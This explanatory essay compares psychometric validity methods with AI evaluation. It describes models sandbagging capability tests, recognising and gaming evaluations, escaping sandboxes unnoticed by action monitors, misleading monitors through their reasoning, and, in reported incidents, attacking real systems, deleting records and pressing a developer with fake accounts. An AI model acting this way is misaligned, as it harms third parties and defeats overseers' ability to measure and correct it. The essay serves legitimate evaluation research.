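A rule can require new tests when a model's dangerous-capability score rises, but it works only if the score reflects what the model can do. If a model deliberately underperformed, its score could stay flat while its ability grew.

Psychologists distinguish tests of *maximum performance* from tests of *typical behaviour*. A typing test measures how fast people can type, so it assumes that they are trying. A questionnaire about punctuality measures what people usually do, so it works badly if they try to look good. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure maximum performance, while an alignment evaluation is meant to measure typical behaviour. When a model underperforms on purpose, its capability score depends partly on typical behaviour too, because it reflects the model's tendency to cooperate with the test.

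### Paying pupils to try

Effort affects test scores even when nobody wants to fail. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) showed this in two American and four Shanghai high schools. Pupils had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past rounds of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. Some pupils were offered no money. The others received $25 in an envelope, or a similar amount in Chinese currency, and lost $1 for each wrong or missing answer. The researchers assigned pupils to the two groups at random, mostly by whole class. They announced the money only as the test began, so it could affect effort but not preparation.

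The study's 2017 working paper, which covered three of the Shanghai schools, gives the fullest results. Gneezy and colleagues found that payment raised American scores by about 1.5 questions, from an average of about 10, but barely changed Shanghai scores. In the second half of the test, payment raised the American pupils' response rate by about 10 percentage points. The paid pupils also got a larger share of their answers right, so they were not just guessing more. The money did little for the weakest pupils, who probably did not know the material.

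A similar improvement on PISA itself would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking. That estimate is rough, because two schools cannot represent the country and payment might have a different effect in the real survey. But the experiment is good evidence that a low score can reflect low effort as well as low ability.

### How psychologists detect feigned impairment

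Some people have a reason to do badly on a test. For example, a poor memory score may help someone seeking compensation for a head injury. Psychologists call faking for this kind of gain *malingering*. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner et al., 2021) gives the profession's guidance on detecting it.

One method is the forced-choice test. Suppose an examiner shows a patient 50 pictures, followed by 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one. The patient has to say which picture in each pair is familiar. A patient with no memory of the pictures would have to guess, and would get about 25 right. The probability of getting 18 or fewer right by guessing is:

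P = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 18)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k items right. Among 1,000 patients with no memory of the pictures, about 32 would score this low by chance, and about 3 would score 15 or fewer. A patient with a score this low has probably recognised many of the pictures and chosen the wrong ones on purpose. Sweet and colleagues accept a score significantly below chance as evidence of deliberate avoidance, and of malingering if the patient has something to gain.

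Most people who fake do not go that far. Someone who recognises every picture and deliberately misses 15 will score 35, well above chance. Psychologists therefore also use tests that look hard but that most people with brain injuries can pass, so someone who fails may be faking. They also look for signs of faking within ordinary tests of memory and attention, and compare the results with medical records and everyday behaviour.

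Designers usually set the cut score so that no more than 10% of people with genuine impairments fail. As a result, many people who fake impairment pass. In two pooled analyses that Sweet and colleagues cite, the tests detected 56% and 69% of invalid performances and wrongly flagged 5% and 10% of valid ones. The chance that a failure reflects faking also depends on how common faking is. With a detection rate of 69% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a person who fails has an 82% chance of having performed invalidly if 40% of those tested do so, but a 55% chance if only 15% do.

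For this reason, Sweet and colleagues advise against inferring malingering from a single failure, unless the score is significantly below chance. They support a threshold of two or more failures when a patient has taken no more than seven to nine of these tests. If seven tests were independent and each wrongly flagged 10% of honest patients, 52% would fail at least one and 15% at least two. Data from real patients suggest fewer false alarms than simulations do. The profession has no agreed threshold for larger numbers of tests.

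Two failures show that the scores are unreliable, but not why. A psychologist who suspects malingering must also consider the person's incentives and rule out conditions such as dementia. Sometimes the evidence doesn't even settle whether the scores are valid. *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity* (Erdodi, 2022) combined several indicators for 452 adults and found that "indeterminate" was a legitimate third result between pass and fail.

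AI evaluators could use that third category. They can reject a doubtful score without establishing the model's intentions. If a low score might not reflect the model's ability, whatever the reason, it cannot support a claim that the model is safe.

### Applying the clinical tests to AI models

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the below-chance method on three small language models. Each was told to underperform on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 scores, one for each model in each subject, was significantly below that.

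Two of the models largely ignored the instruction to underperform. When told to choose the least likely answer instead, they scored as low as 2.4%, so they could avoid correct answers. The third, Meta's Llama-3-8B, underperformed by favouring certain answer letters. When Cacioli reordered the options in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the model still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72% of the questions whose correct answer was E and on 4% of those whose correct answer was A. Its normal score was 38%.

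An evaluator could spot this pattern by counting the letters. But Cacioli found the pattern in only one model, does not know how often this check would cause false alarms, and expects it to be less useful with more sophisticated models.

Below-chance scores and odd answer patterns expose only crude underperformance. A model that lowered its score evenly from 80% to 50% would still be far above chance and could look like an ordinary weaker model. Person-fit statistics, which flag improbable patterns of answers, also work poorly when behaviour changes throughout a test. Researchers have shown that frontier models can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance.

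Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder trial in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and another team had to identify them. In 160 person-hours, the second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that were not underperforming, and the only model it considered fit for release was an underperformer. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on a reviewer's impression.

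Clinical researchers have better evidence about their methods because they can study real claimants as well as volunteers told to fake. Sweet and colleagues don't consider studies of volunteers enough on their own to validate a test. But the AI experiments depend on the equivalent of volunteers, models that researchers told or trained to underperform. Nobody has a large group of models known to underperform on purpose without researchers inducing it.

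The consequences of error also differ. A false alarm in a clinic can deprive an injured person of compensation, which is a good reason to limit false alarms to 10%. With an AI model, missing deliberate underperformance is usually the worse mistake, so evaluators could reasonably use a check that flags 30% of honest models if it also catches nearly all the dishonest ones.

### Testing a version that does not refuse

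Because developers can alter a model between tests, they sometimes also test a *helpful-only* version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested such a version of Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, which is evidence of how the released model behaves. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself. This second result is evidence of what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals.

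Safeguards outside the model's training can hide ability too. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model in two configurations. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A biology test of Fable 5 could therefore measure the safeguards more than the model's knowledge.

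A helpful-only version may still underperform. Taylor and colleagues found that training underperforming models not to refuse did not restore their hidden abilities. They warn that training aimed only at open refusals could even accidentally cause hidden underperformance. The helpful-only version may also lack skills that the released model gained in later training, so evaluators should compare the two on harmless tasks. If the released model is much better at ordinary programming, for example, the helpful-only version's hacking score is probably too low.

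### Training a model to show its ability

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, in this case on a small set of correct answers to similar tasks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as the most widely used way to recover hidden ability. The reasoning is that a model needs only a few examples to start using a skill it already has, but many more to learn a new one.

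In the trial by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. But the investigating team classified only two of the five models correctly when it was allowed to use training. It ran out of time for some tests, and training sometimes also improved the models that were not underperforming on purpose.

A rise in the score therefore does not prove that a model was underperforming on purpose, but a developer can make a safety decision without that proof. If a model passes 20% of hacking tasks before a little training and 55% afterwards, the developer should plan for a model that can pass 55%, because someone else who could train the model might get the same result.

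Training that raises a new model's score to 55% may have taught the skill instead of revealing it. Evaluators can investigate this by giving the same training to an older model they believe lacks the skill. If the older model's score rises only from 20% to 25%, the new model probably had most of the ability already. If the older model also reaches 55%, the training may have taught both models. A skill that training can teach would still matter for a model that anyone can download and train.

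The demonstrations also have to resemble the test. Training the models on tasks where they performed normally did not restore their performance on the tasks where they underperformed. This is a serious limitation when testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need someone who can do the task correctly to produce the demonstrations, which may themselves be hazardous.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) offers a partial solution, which is to adjust a model's internal activity instead of training it. Across 11 models that researchers had made to underperform, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the lowered score and the normal one, about as much as fine-tuning. An adjustment based on school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge, so evaluators might not need dangerous demonstrations.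 However, the right adjustment depended on whether prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance. Evaluators of a new model would not know the cause, so they would have to try several adjustments.

Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to elicit hidden abilities from models made to underperform for research than from models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. Their results are also limited to tests with clear right answers. Fine-tuning is a strong check when it raises a score, but when it does not, the model could still have abilities the training failed to reach.

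### Repeating the test and checking earlier versions

Evaluators can rerun a test from the same starting state and change one condition, much as Gneezy and colleagues paid some pupils and not others. For example, evaluators could tell the model in half the runs that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use, and in the other half that the score has no consequences.

Suppose the model passes 45% of 400 independent runs when it expects restrictions and 60% of 400 when it does not. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap. The evaluators should reject the lower score as a measure of ability. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might underperform in both conditions or recognise both as tests.

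Evaluators can also compare a model's checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Suppose a model passes 40%, 48% and 55% of hacking tasks at successive checkpoints but only 30% in its final version, while its general programming continues to improve. The model may be underperforming on purpose, the developer may have deliberately removed its hacking knowledge, or later training may have damaged that knowledge. If a few demonstrations bring the score back to 55%, the ability was probably still there. Checkpoints are less useful if the model began underperforming before it first showed the ability, because its scores would not drop.

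Psychologists treat a large mismatch between test results and everyday behaviour as a warning sign, and AI developers can make the same comparison. If a model finds only 10% of the software flaws in a test but engineers regularly use it to find similar flaws at work, the developer has good reason to doubt the test score. This check takes little effort, but it cannot reveal abilities that nobody has used.

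### When the developer benefits from a low score

All these methods take time, and the company that pays for the work usually benefits from a low score. Psychologists who test children face a similar problem they call *malingering by proxy*, in which a parent or carer pressures a child to do badly for the adult's gain. A dishonest developer could likewise train a model to fail weapons tests. The trial by Taylor and colleagues partly represents this case.

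Weak elicitation is a more ordinary problem and requires no dishonesty. If a model does badly after two days of work on its prompts and tools, staff facing a release date have little reason to spend another month trying to raise the score. They would then be unable to tell whether the model had reached its limit or could do better with more work.

Developers could reduce this problem by deciding, before they see any results, how much elicitation to do, and by reporting how the score changes with effort. If a model passes 18% of tasks after two days of work, 29% after ten and 31% after thirty, more work of the same kind will probably add little. If the figures are 18%, 27% and 39%, the score is still rising and the developer has no basis for treating 39% as the limit. Even a score that has levelled off could be misleading if the staff kept trying variations of one poor method.

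A developer could therefore test its evaluators too. Someone outside the evaluation team could give the team a model with a known but hidden ability, mixed in with ordinary models. Suppose this model can pass 60% of the tasks, but the team gets it to pass only 30%. If the same team then reports that a new model can pass 20%, the developer should not assume that 20% is close to the new model's true ability.

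## What if the model recognises that it is being tested?

Evaluators who are good at drawing out a model's abilities may still learn little about how it behaves when nobody is testing it. An alignment evaluation is useful only if the model's behaviour during the test is typical of its behaviour elsewhere. People often behave differently when they know they are being watched. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so their speed near it is a poor guide to their speed on an empty road.

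*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether this is explicit in the text it generates or detectable only in its internal activity. Psychologists who test job applicants and patients have studied a similar problem in people for decades.

### How people answer when they want the job

A personality questionnaire might ask job applicants whether they always finish what they start, and most can guess which answer the employer wants. When researchers tell people to make a good impression, their scores typically rise by about half a standard deviation or more, according to Viswesvaran and Ones's *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (1999).

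Real applicants seem to exaggerate less. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) pooled studies that compared applicants with people who had no job at stake. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, which puts the average applicant above about 67% of the comparison group. They scored 0.44 higher on emotional stability and 0.11 higher on extraversion. Some of the gap in conscientiousness may be real, since people who apply for jobs may be more conscientious than those who don't.

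Test designers have tried to catch exaggeration with *lie scales*, which consist of claims that few people could truthfully make, such as never having been late. The MMPI, a clinical questionnaire from the 1940s, has one. But some people do make these claims truthfully, and *Role of Social Desirability in Personality Testing for Personnel Selection* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss, 1996) found that correcting scores for such answers did not improve predictions of job performance. Warning applicants not to fake works somewhat better. *Do Warnings Not to Fake Reduce Faking?* (Dwight and Donovan, 2003) put the average effect at 0.23 standard deviations. But a warning could make the problem worse with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because it could reveal that the model is being tested.

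Another approach is to observe people without their knowledge. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May secretly copied schoolchildren's answers before letting the children mark their own papers, so any later changes showed who had cheated. This measured what the children did instead of what they claimed they would do. But children who cheated in one situation were often honest in another. A concealed test avoids faking, but evaluators still need to test behaviour in many situations.

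### Human questionnaires given to AI models

Researchers have given human questionnaires to language models, hoping to measure their values quickly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with how the models handled realistic tasks. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race.

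The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did. Scores on the sexism and racism tests correlated moderately (0.47), as they do in human studies. But many models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time.

The scores also predicted behaviour poorly. On sexism and racism, models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse in the tasks. Larger models within a family often scored as less racist on the questionnaire but made more biased housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about women or race may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. They used only one task for each trait (morality was measured by advice on dilemmas),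 so results from another task might have matched the questionnaire scores better. Still, anyone who had checked only the correlation between the two questionnaires would have been falsely reassured.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give further reasons to doubt that a model's answers predict how it would behave as an agent, connected to tools that let it act. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would receive a stream of lunch plans, policy documents and emails, one of which mentions the replacement. It would have to notice that email, work out its significance and carry out any plan in many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard the strength of the connection between answers and behaviour as an open empirical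 question.

Evaluators can avoid questionnaires by putting an agent in a simulated workplace and watching what it does. This evidence is much closer to the behaviour of interest, but the agent may recognise the simulation.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can look for evidence that a model recognises a test in both its statements and its internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to turn its internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text has probably captured much of the information in the activity. The method can detect signs that a model recognises an evaluation even when it never says so.

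O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives other figures, from AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives more. The newest come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

| Setting | What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
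|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests of Opus 4.6 | Tests the model correctly identified | 80% (72% for its predecessor) | O’Brien |
| AISI tests of Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness | 2.3% (11% for its predecessor) | O’Brien |
| One alignment evaluation of Opus 4.7 | Transcripts in which the model stated its awareness | About 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding problems) | Problems with internal signs of awareness | 26% | Anthropic |
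| A test of destructive actions while coding | Internal signs of awareness | 16% | Anthropic |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Internal signs of awareness | Under 1% | Anthropic |
| Behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which internal awareness appeared to shape a choice | 43% | cheema |

These rates measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%. But the figures consistently show that models recognise tests much more often than they mention it. In the destructive-coding test, awareness showed up in 16% of cases, but the model never stated it.

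The low rate in real conversations is evidence that the method does not detect evaluation awareness in every transcript. Real programming work would be a better comparison for SWE-bench, since ordinary conversations differ from coding problems in many other ways. The method can also produce false details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

The Mythos 5.2 figure is up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. To produce it, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness was connected to a concrete choice. But cheema finds the wording and disclosure too unclear to be sure how common awareness was, and complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. This effect matters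 because a model that recognises a test in 43% of audits and behaves no differently is less worrying than a model that recognises one in 5% and hides serious misconduct each time. Anthropic does acknowledge some of the uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### The Evaluation Differential

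Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure of the effect on behaviour, which they call the *Evaluation Differential*:

differential = rate under test − rate in use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer wants to claim that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in real use. Suppose other evidence indicates a differential of −20 percentage points. Then:

rate in use = 5% − (−20 points) = 25%

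The model passes the test but schemes far too often in use. Any differential below −5 points would break the 10% limit. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, but not absurdly large by human standards. To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest dividing the differential by the standard deviation of the scores. Here that gives about −0.58, while the gap for job applicants' conscientiousness was 0.45.

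If half the runs in a benchmark look like tests to the model and half look like ordinary use, the average score cannot show whether the model behaves differently in the two halves.

| | Misconduct when a run looks like a test | Misconduct when a run looks like ordinary use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model B | 0% | 10% | 5% |

The two models have the same average, but model B would misbehave twice as often with real users. More runs would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not show this difference. If every run looked like a test, model B would score 0% and appear safer than model A.

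Splitting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test only partly solves the problem. A model that recognises a test often doesn't say so, and the runs in which it recognises one may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the most blatant temptations may be the easiest to recognise as tests and also the hardest to resist.

A better method is to give the model the same task in two settings, one with the usual signs of a test and one that resembles ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues would ask people to try to tell the two settings apart without labels, and would then remove the clues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. The scoring rule has to be the same in both settings, or a stricter judge in one could make the model seem to behave differently when it doesn't.

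The everyday setting is hard to construct. People use a model in many ways, and the differential may vary among them. The model may also notice clues that people miss. Some tests have no everyday version. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If evaluators cannot build a credible everyday version, they should report the differential as unknown. Vishwarupe and colleagues also want outsiders to help define ordinary use, because a developer working alone could choose a setting that makes its test look accurate.

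Even with a good everyday setting, estimating the difference takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in 5% of 400 test runs and 10% of 400 everyday runs, the 95% range for the difference (test minus everyday) is roughly −9 to −1 percentage points. A comparison of this size would be almost useless for misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

Some conclusions hold even if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model that builds a working cyberattack during a test can build one, whether or not it recognised the test. Claims about how often a model will do something are less secure. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, in research by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. Recognising a test can therefore change the result, but the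 research does not provide the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because the model was still being tested when its reasoning was suppressed.

### Four attacks during simulated exercises

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but an error had left it connected.

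Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system but stopped when it realised that another target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but another error prevented it, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

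Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic tested that claim by showing other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It explained most of the evidence away, at one point treating security companies' scanners as actors in the exercise.

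The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. When they added a line stating that the target was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original upload plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

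These results fit a model that leans towards whatever interpretation lets it continue, but they don't establish whether it was sincere. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. However, the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, and it admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private (27% compared with 13%).

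Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their rates might therefore be lower in a real system, in which case the differential would be positive. The rates might also be similar, if the models drew the same wrong conclusion as Mythos 5. An evaluator who assumes that models always behave better during tests could misread a result like this. Developers should train models not to cause harm based on a guess that the environment is simulated, since the guess may be wrong.

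A separate incident at AISI shows how hard it is to tell why models' behaviour has improved. AISI had deliberately left internet access on for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters for release decisions because only better training would be likely to carry over to real use.

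### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Evaluators can give a model past tasks from consenting users, keep the ordinary clutter of files and messages, and let the test run as long as a real job would. Anthropic's incidents unfolded over 10 to 34 hours of work, and the company is adding tests that run for thousands of turns. It is also trying to fix a simpler giveaway. Language models play the people in its simulations, so those people write like language models.

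Realistic tests also carry a risk that the researchers who observed children in the 1920s did not face. A child who secretly changes an answer harms nobody, but a model that attacks a real server could cause harm. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. A sealed copy of the internet is safer, but a capable model may notice what is missing.

Evaluators can also try to change what the model concludes about its surroundings, as in the OpenAI and Apollo work. If a model's misconduct rate stays near 5% whether or not researchers suppress signs of awareness, the test result becomes more credible. If the rate rises to 15% when they do, the developer has reason to plan for at least that rate. The intervention could damage the model's judgement in other ways, so researchers should check that its ordinary performance has not changed.

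### Reading the reasoning and the internal activity

Evaluators can gather evidence about response processes by reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test or chose an action because of how it would look. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends more research into this approach and more investment in it, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

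The warning has held up. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary by 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also, in principle, recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without leaving a written trace. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told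 to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

Watching a model's actions can only partly replace watching its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

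Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the repository incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that the model had attacked real targets because it believed the targets were simulated, and in September they acknowledged that they had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. Evaluators should therefore judge the actions both with and without the reasoning, and investigate when the two judgements differ.

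Internal activity is harder for a model to tailor to an audience, but the methods for studying it are expensive and sometimes produce false descriptions, and outsiders usually need the developer's help to use them. Signs that a model represents its situation as a test also do not prove that this changed its behaviour. For now, internal evidence is most useful for choosing which results to check with a second, more realistic test.

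### Monitoring after release

Employers put new staff on probation because candidates can seem better in an interview than they prove to be at work. Developers can do the same with an AI model by releasing it to a limited group, watching what it does and expanding access gradually. This measures behaviour in real use directly, so nobody has to build a convincing imitation of real use.

Monitoring a model in use can also detect rare behaviour. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it. A service with a million sessions a day would have about ten cases daily, which a good monitor might catch. Developers could then compare the rates in use with their earlier test results and learn how far to trust the next test.

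Monitoring after release detects harm only once it has happened, which is tolerable for rude answers but unacceptable for help with a weapon. It also raises privacy questions, can miss harm, and does not work for models that people run on their own computers. O'Brien recommends that US policymakers commission standards for monitoring, and notes that good practice and even common terminology are still at an early stage. Monitoring therefore supplements testing before release, and a developer that cannot estimate its Evaluation Differential should restrict early access more tightly.

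### Should evaluators tell a model that it is being tested?

The Standards call for testers to tell human test-takers in advance about a test, its purpose and how their scores will be used, as far as this is compatible with obtaining valid responses. Testers should also obtain informed consent, with exceptions such as routine school testing. Psychologists may sometimes deceive people in research, but under their ethics code they are expected to show that the study justifies it and that no other method would work, and to explain the deception afterwards.

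The case for concealing tests from models is that disclosure could defeat the tests' purpose. A fire inspector who announces every visit sees only restaurants that have had time to prepare. In most of these tests, the public also has more at stake than the model does. The reasons for telling people that they are being tested, such as their interest in controlling what happens to them, may not apply to an AI model. A developer that gave up concealed tests would have to rely more on monitoring after release, when mistakes can hurt people.

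One objection to concealment is that models may learn to suspect that real situations are tests if developers constantly present invented ones as real. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulations. Concealment may also stop working as models get better at recognising tests. And some people think that AI models might have interests of their own, in which case deceiving them would need a justification, as it does with people.

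As a compromise, developers could tell models that some of their work will be a test and that they should always act as though the consequences may be real. Call centres do something similar when they tell staff that supervisors listen to some calls but not which ones. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, as cheema quotes them, already come close to this. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and allows it to mention its suspicion. A general notice would avoid much of the deception while keeping individual tests concealed. Evaluators would still have to measure whether the model follows the instruction, because it could agree with the principle whenever asked and still behave differently when it thinks it is unobserved.

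## What must be documented, and who checks the testers?

If evaluators test a model in two settings, spend weeks drawing out its abilities and replace every leaked question, people outside the company will know only if someone documents it. The testing professions treat this documentation as part of the test. The 2014 Standards devote a chapter to it, "Supporting Documentation for Tests", and much of the Standards' influence comes from outsiders who read such documentation and act on what they find.

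### What a technical manual contains

The main record is the *technical manual*, in which a test's makers explain how they built it and present the evidence for using it. An outsider should be able to tell from the manual whether the test suits a particular purpose. According to California's State Personnel Board, test documents typically cover the nature of the test, its intended use, how it was developed, how to administer and score it, and the evidence on its validity and reliability. Under the 2014 edition, developers should also describe the people whose results they relied on, and revise the documents after any substantial change to the test.

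Real manuals follow this outline. ACT, the company behind an American college admissions test, lists manuals in its *Technical Documentation* that cover development, scaling, equating and validity evidence. Smarter Balanced, a group of American states that share school tests, starts its technical report with the test's intended purposes. For each purpose, *Chapter 1 Validity* then directs readers to the evidence for or against it.

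A manual should also discourage conclusions that the evidence does not support. *The Role of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (Lyons and Hall, 2016) quotes a standard saying that if a likely interpretation of the scores has not been evaluated, the developer should make that clear and strongly caution users against it. The Buros Center for Testing, an American institute that reviews and accredits tests, also expects testing programmes to describe the misuses they anticipate (*Standards for Accreditation of Testing Programs*, 2017). For a virology benchmark, a suitable warning would be that a low score does not show whether the model could help a beginner in a laboratory.

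Even good documents can be hard to use. Lyons and Hall give the example of a school superintendent who is choosing a test to help judge teachers and may struggle to tell which standards the district must meet and which the test company must meet. They recommend that test companies link each procedure in their reports to the standard it meets and state which duties belong to the user. An official reading a long report on an AI model would benefit from the same help.

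### The biology section of a system card

The closest AI equivalent of a technical manual is the *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and explain its release decision. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, includes biology results that affected how the company released the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards against helping with weapons, so it released the model with those safeguards.

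In one of the tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%.

| What a technical manual would contain | What the Opus 4 card provides on biology |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision about safeguards that the results inform |
| Warnings | A statement that Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, only that it could not rule this out |
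| Development of the items | Short descriptions of the tests and the names of outside partners, but no statistics on individual questions |
| Samples | Few details about the people in the planning trial, which was small |
| Error | Margins for the trial (plus or minus 13 points for both groups) |
| Administration | The use of versions without safeguards, and the fact that the slowest tests used an earlier version of the model |
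| Scoring | Outside graders who used a detailed rubric, but not the rubric itself |
| Cut scores | Thresholds for most tests with brief reasons, but no record of an expert panel |
| Revision | Results for particular versions, with a new card for each later model |

The card is strongest on administration. It states that the evaluators removed the model's refusals. If they hadn't, a low score would mean little. The card is weaker on samples and scoring, so readers have little basis for judging whether the 38-point gap would hold for other people or under other graders.

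The result also needs a prominent warning about extrapolation, because being able to write a good plan does not mean being able to build a working weapon. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, also run in 2025, access to leading models did not noticeably raise the share of people who completed the core tasks. The two trials differed in participants, models and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. But someone who knew only about the planning trial could easily overestimate how much the models help in practice.

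### Reporting rules written for AI

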